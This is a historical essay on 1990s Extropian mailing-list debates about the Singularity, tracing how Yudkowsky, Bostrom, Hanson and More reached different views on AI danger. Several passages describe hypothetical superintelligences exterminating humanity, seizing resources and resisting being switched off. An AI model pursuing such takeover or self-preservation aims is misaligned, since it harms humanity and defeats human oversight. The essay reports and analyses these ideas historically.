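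Hanson also rejected the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason in general terms about many kinds of minds, including more capable ones. Finney argued similarly that a butterfly makes a good, if limited, prediction when it treats a human as a possible threat and flies away, and that people might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable but said he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible.

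By 18 September Yudkowsky was mocking the debate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Hanson, an economist, sees rapid but knowable growth, and Yudkowsky, a "cognitive engineer", sees intelligence tearing up the foundations of the world. More had made the same observation about economists and computer scientists.

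### Danger from the machines

Before 1998, Extropians were discussing whether machines might harm or replace people. Tabarrok, who read through the list's archive, was constantly surprised at how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) subscribers had already covered in 1996. This is a broad impression that may include dangers from nanotechnology as well as AI. The 1998 debate gives more detail.

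Vinge wrote that the Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. He most feared an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. In the final hours both would take very big risks, and the result "might be a real extinction event". The danger in this scenario comes from haste and does not require the machines to have bad intentions.

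Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have the values of its creators unless they made a serious mistake, and he saw no reason why it should rebel merely because it was intelligent. But he didn't think intelligence alone would give it good aims. Its only purpose might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. In 1998 he presented this example mainly as a point about logic, because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. He accepted, though, that a superintelligence could get unintended values by accident.

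Yudkowsky saw that a machine told to serve humans could end up exterminating them if its understanding of "serve" changed. He concluded that programmers should not impose goals at all, a view he later abandoned. He wanted them to let the AI work out what is truly good, using temporary goals arranged to collapse and leave it inert if its reasoning failed. He did not know whether a Singularity would improve people or take them apart "for spare atoms", but said that if he had to choose, he would side with the Singularity. These views assumed that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would find and act on them. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if moral questions have no true answers.

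Two commentators gave reasons for doubting that machines would take over. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might want different resources from people and so have little reason to dominate them, much as people and bacteria both thrive. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, argued that competing groups and early prototypes would probably prevent any one owner of a superintelligence from gaining unlimited power. Neither argument rules out the kind of accident Bostrom described.

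In the open discussion people mentioned danger more casually. Finney warned on 7 September that if some people pushed ahead while others held back, the strain on society might end in catastrophe. On 20 September Mitchell Porter, who had also written a commentary, said he had settled the disputed questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, and that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain". The October post that gave 2025 as the likely date listed two disasters that could make people miss the Singularity: a devastating war, and "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that got out of control and ate the world.

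In his commentary, More did not discuss what a superintelligence might want. He described one that needs money and partners, and so has to trade and cooperate with everyone else. If the constraints he listed are real, they would also limit the harm a hostile machine could do, but he did not make that argument. He came closest to the subject in his last lines, where he promised to treat all computers with the greatest respect in case he was wrong, and added that he was their friend.

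## How did Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson reach different conclusions?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether high intelligence brings good values with it, and whether one machine could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky at first believed both, so he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Between 2000 and 2002 he stopped believing that intelligence brings good values, but he still thought one machine could outgrow the world, and he now wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. Bostrom had never thought that intelligence alone would make a machine good, and by 2003 he ranked avoiding extinction above every other transhumanist aim. Hanson worries much less because he doubts that any single AI project will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

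### Yudkowsky's first years on the list

In *Sites* (1996), posted on 18 November, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky announced two web pages to the Extropians. In one, "Staring into the Singularity", he tried to show that people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and he proposed reaching the Singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life. The other was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology.

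Ten days later Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would come in about 2025. He assumed that the brain performed 10^17 operations a second and computers at the time 10^12, a gap of about 17 doublings. With a doubling every eighteen months, computers would match the brain in roughly 25 years. After that they would do the research themselves, and by the reasoning that Hanson disputed in 1998, computing power would become infinite within three more years. Yudkowsky admitted in the same message that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

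Some subscribers were already tired of the subject. Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship" and saw no more support for the Singularity than for the claim that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, agreed and pretended to confuse the Singularity with the Rapture, the event in which some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

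Yudkowsky answered the critics on 2 December, addressing "Lyle and More" by name. He separated the problems that people had to solve before the Singularity from those they could leave until afterwards, and he put the question of whether the Powers (Vinge's word for vastly superhuman minds) would be ethical in the second group. For the time being, he wrote, "of course" was enough of an answer. At this stage he ranked AI last among the practical tasks and intelligence augmentation first, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. In that respect he was still close to More.

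Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls a debate from 1997 or 1998 in which other technophiles argued that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. When some of them talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material, he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. While arguing, he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he already planned to do rather than slow down.

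He also had a philosophical argument for hurrying, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose there is a probability p that life has a meaning. The expected value of any action is then

p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

because if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth nothing. The second term is the same for every action, so one can ignore it and act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover what the meaning is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that it would exterminate humanity must think either that extermination is right or that nothing is right, and in the second case there is nothing wrong with building it.

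Yudkowsky's arithmetic is fine, but he was wrong to assign zero value to a world in which no argument about right and wrong could compel every possible mind. He assumed that nothing would matter in such a world, but people there would still care very much whether they died.

On 6 March 1999 Yudkowsky argued on the list that Extropians should define "extropy" by the beliefs they actually shared, much as one might describe the readers of *Wired* magazine. Another subscriber, Timothy Bates, thought this was like defining democracy in terms of democrats. Yudkowsky's summary of the common ground included unlimited intelligence, complete dominion over the physical universe and absolute freedom from coercion, but did not single out AI. He gave More's text no special authority over what an Extropian was. That same month he launched a separate mailing list, announced in *LIST* (1999), for people who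 wanted to reach the Singularity together.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky also wrote principles for the new group. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, "and who works to that end". He had drafted the text in 1999 and was still revising it in April 2001. An older definition, by someone else, had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, but Yudkowsky did not count belief as enough. He scored people who help when a chance comes up at 25 per cent, those who look for chances at 50, and those who plan and create them at 80.

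In version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles (1998), More had listed AI as one of fifteen technologies. Yudkowsky thought that greater-than-human intelligence would decide what happened with the others. He accepted that it could also come from changing the brain or linking it to computers, provided that this involved better hardware and not just a new philosophy. But he strongly favoured AI, and he expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short planet-wide war. Sooner or later, he wrote, somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could only choose which came first.

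More and Yudkowsky also differed on who would change. More wrote for individuals who choose to improve themselves. Yudkowsky expected the whole species to change, as if by "a tidal wave washing across a pond", and did not think anyone's ideology would make a difference. He therefore required Singularitarians to share whatever fate they expected for most of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind. He added that a Friendly AI might respect each person's choices. This would restore some of More's individualism, but it would depend on the AI.

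Unlike More, Yudkowsky named a danger from machines with goals of their own. He wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and "we get broken up into spare atoms". He still wanted to go ahead. Even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal for all of humanity, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. More, who valued technology as a means to better lives, had written nothing like this. Yudkowsky first departed from the Extropian Principles by being keener on AI than More was.

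He stayed close to the Extropians on regulation. He compared steering the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He argued that bans would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass one against AI.

The text mixes older and newer opinions because he kept revising it. In one passage he recalls a time when he was sure that being superintelligent meant being super-ethical. He adds in brackets that this is "probably true", but that he does not know whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to people. By April 2001 he had begun to doubt his old view but had not given it up.

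### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's doubt had started in 2000 with what he took for a small gap in his argument, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. His first answer was that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect their wishes either. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and back a rival that did respect their wishes. Their opposition could get in the way of a superintelligence that might be the right thing to build after all.

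Yudkowsky had been involved in the Singularity Institute from its start in July 2000, a date he gives in *The Plan to Singularity*. Goertzel traces the Institute to discussions on the Singularitarian list. Yudkowsky wanted in particular to be fair to Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and probably did not want to die. He therefore tried to design a fallback morality, a set of values for the machine to follow if pure reason gave it none. That forced him to ask how a programmer would write values into an AI, and his mysterious idea of rightness did not help him answer.

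Yudkowsky published his first full answer, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in June 2001. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans (Yudkowsky 2001). He ruled out any design that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because a machine that keeps improving would outgrow such safeguards. He also advised designers to assume they could not restrain the AI by force.

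Yudkowsky discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity without needing to be hostile to anyone. He argued that everyone who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so something in people's minds must make that judgement. If an AI could fully understand how they make it, programmers might not have to settle for a crude list of prohibitions. But an AI could understand the judgement without acting on it, and he devoted much of the document to the design of goal systems. He still wanted to go ahead with AI. In the contents list, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and selective support with a plus.

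In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky says the last step came from a science-fiction story he never finished. The plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. A machine of this kind needs some way to rank outcomes, but it will work equally well with any ranking. It could therefore be superb at steering the world and still steer it towards something nobody wants.

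Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 AI design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". The AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He had meant it to discover its real purpose along the way, so it would presumably have kept collecting resources useful for any purpose without ever finding its own.

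Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in late 2002 he decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build an AI safely. He compared his earlier plans to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. He had clever arguments for taking the step, but they would not have kept a mine from going off.

This account should be read with some caution because Yudkowsky wrote it about six years later as a lesson for other would-be AI builders, could hardly bear to reread his old work, and was unsure of the order of events. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final realisation in 2003, while a reader who commented on the 2008 series remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did. The texts from 2001 do support the middle of the story, because they show that he had a theory of Friendly AI and did not want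 to slow down.

A commenter called Roko objected that plenty of minds, including his own, are not optimisation processes of this kind, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become them. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not consistently maximise anything. If Roko is right, a superintelligence may not pursue one goal without limit, and Yudkowsky's worst case becomes less certain. Even then, Yudkowsky's 1997 argument fails, because it depended on great intelligence guaranteeing good aims.

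By 2023 Yudkowsky had also abandoned the Extropian view of regulation. When over a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on scaling up AI models, he replied in *TIME* that it did not go nearly far enough and that the scaling had to stop entirely, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence. They want governments to enforce an international ban, which is also their answer to his old worry about rogue states. In a hostile profile, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) remarks on how dramatically he has changed his mind and attributes his position partly to "a very modern fear of a techno-deity".

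### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom had less to retract. More thanked him for comments on the drafts of version 3.0, and that same year Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence could have a pointless aim. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) shared More's hope of a posthuman future but wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism". He counted a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential risk, alongside extinction. He called avoiding such risks the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, because extinction would prevent anyone from becoming posthuman. He also considered whether it would be acceptable to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with six billion similar people. Yudkowsky had been willing to contemplate a worse exchange two years earlier, but Bostrom thought even this one would be plainly wrong, because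 human beings "are not disposable".

Bostrom counted the 150,000 people who die every day without access to enhancement technology as a reason to develop it quickly, other things being equal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* concentrated on the danger. In it he argued that almost any final goal would give a superintelligence reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he returned to the daily deaths and compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argued that for people alive today even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. He favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His position is very different from Yudkowsky's, although both take the danger seriously.

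Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about economics in blog posts in 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep improving its own toolmaking tools until it outgrows the rest of the economy, and asked whether anyone should invest in it. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose research team set out in the 1960s to improve the tools they worked with. They invented the computer mouse and much else, but did not outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson thinks useful innovations come from all over the economy, so a project that works in isolation falls behind. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign itself improves the intelligence it uses to make further improvements, which Engelbart's team could not do with their brains.

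Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly over how much AI projects borrow from each other. Yudkowsky argued that laboratories did their own training and exchanged almost no trained parts, so one of them could get far ahead. A critical wiki biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, objects that companies widely reuse general AI components. More sharing strengthens Hanson's case. Hanson's view has changed little. In 2023 he argued in the magazine *Quillette* that a moratorium on AI would be a mistake, and he still thought it unlikely that one system would suddenly become vastly more powerful.

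### More's reply

More returned to the subject in a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). They discuss three meanings that More gave the word "singularity". The first is the familiar limit to what anyone can foresee. The second is that superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI, in which case "humans have no guaranteed place". The third is More's own idea of a surge, in which people become posthuman in stages, some sooner than others. More expected a surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, most likely around mid-century. He now granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible", but thought superintelligence more likely to emerge from computer networks and their users, or from closer links between people and machines.

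He was most critical of people he called Passive Singularitarians, who treat the Singularity as salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He had noticed that some advocates of very long life apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity but thought halting technological progress was essentially impossible.

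This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Yudkowsky. His definition of a Singularitarian excludes people who only wait, and he had told the list in 1996 that he wanted people to make transhumans as soon as possible. But his early position was partly passive, because he meant to work hard to bring about superintelligence and then leave it to the machine to make sure the result was good.

More began another series of essays on the Singularity in 2025. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment, he asks whether we should expect an intelligence explosion at all, and whether people can do anything to avoid one while keeping change accelerating. In 1998 he had argued only that an explosion was unlikely. But a general pause on AI would fit badly with his other work. In his Proactionary Principle, written in the 2000s, he asks people who want to restrict a technology to count the benefits they would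 lose as well as the harm they would prevent. Someone who follows it could support limits on a particular dangerous system, but would want strong evidence before stopping a whole field.

### Did the list produce AI safety?

Tabarrok, in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, credits the Extropians with much influence on today's online intellectual culture, especially on effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. Minsky and Drexler were well known before the Extropians list existed, so their membership is better evidence of whom the list attracted than of its influence. The list's link to later institutions is stronger evidence of influence. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list was an offshoot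 of the Extropians list, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out of the Singularitarian list.

Subscribers also raised the central worry, that machines might be hostile, early on. In December 1996 Peter McCluskey wrote that the more suddenly electronic minds took over, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between friendly and hostile ones, which he found motivating. Sandberg guessed that the same idea would frighten 95 per cent of people into doing nothing. Eugene Leitl objected that the Singularity was not certain to happen and that belief in it was making people complacent about cryonics research. None of them proposed a way to make the machines friendly.

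Yudkowsky's own history does not fit well with the claim that the list "produced" AI safety. In his first years on the list, he was one of the subscribers most eager to build superintelligence, and the Extropians' hostility to regulation must have encouraged him. By his own account, he changed course because of a worry about a donor, the work of designing a fallback morality, and an unfinished story. The list gave him an audience and some good opponents, but he reached the conclusions he is now known for after he had set up his own mailing list and joined an institute devoted to building superintelligence.
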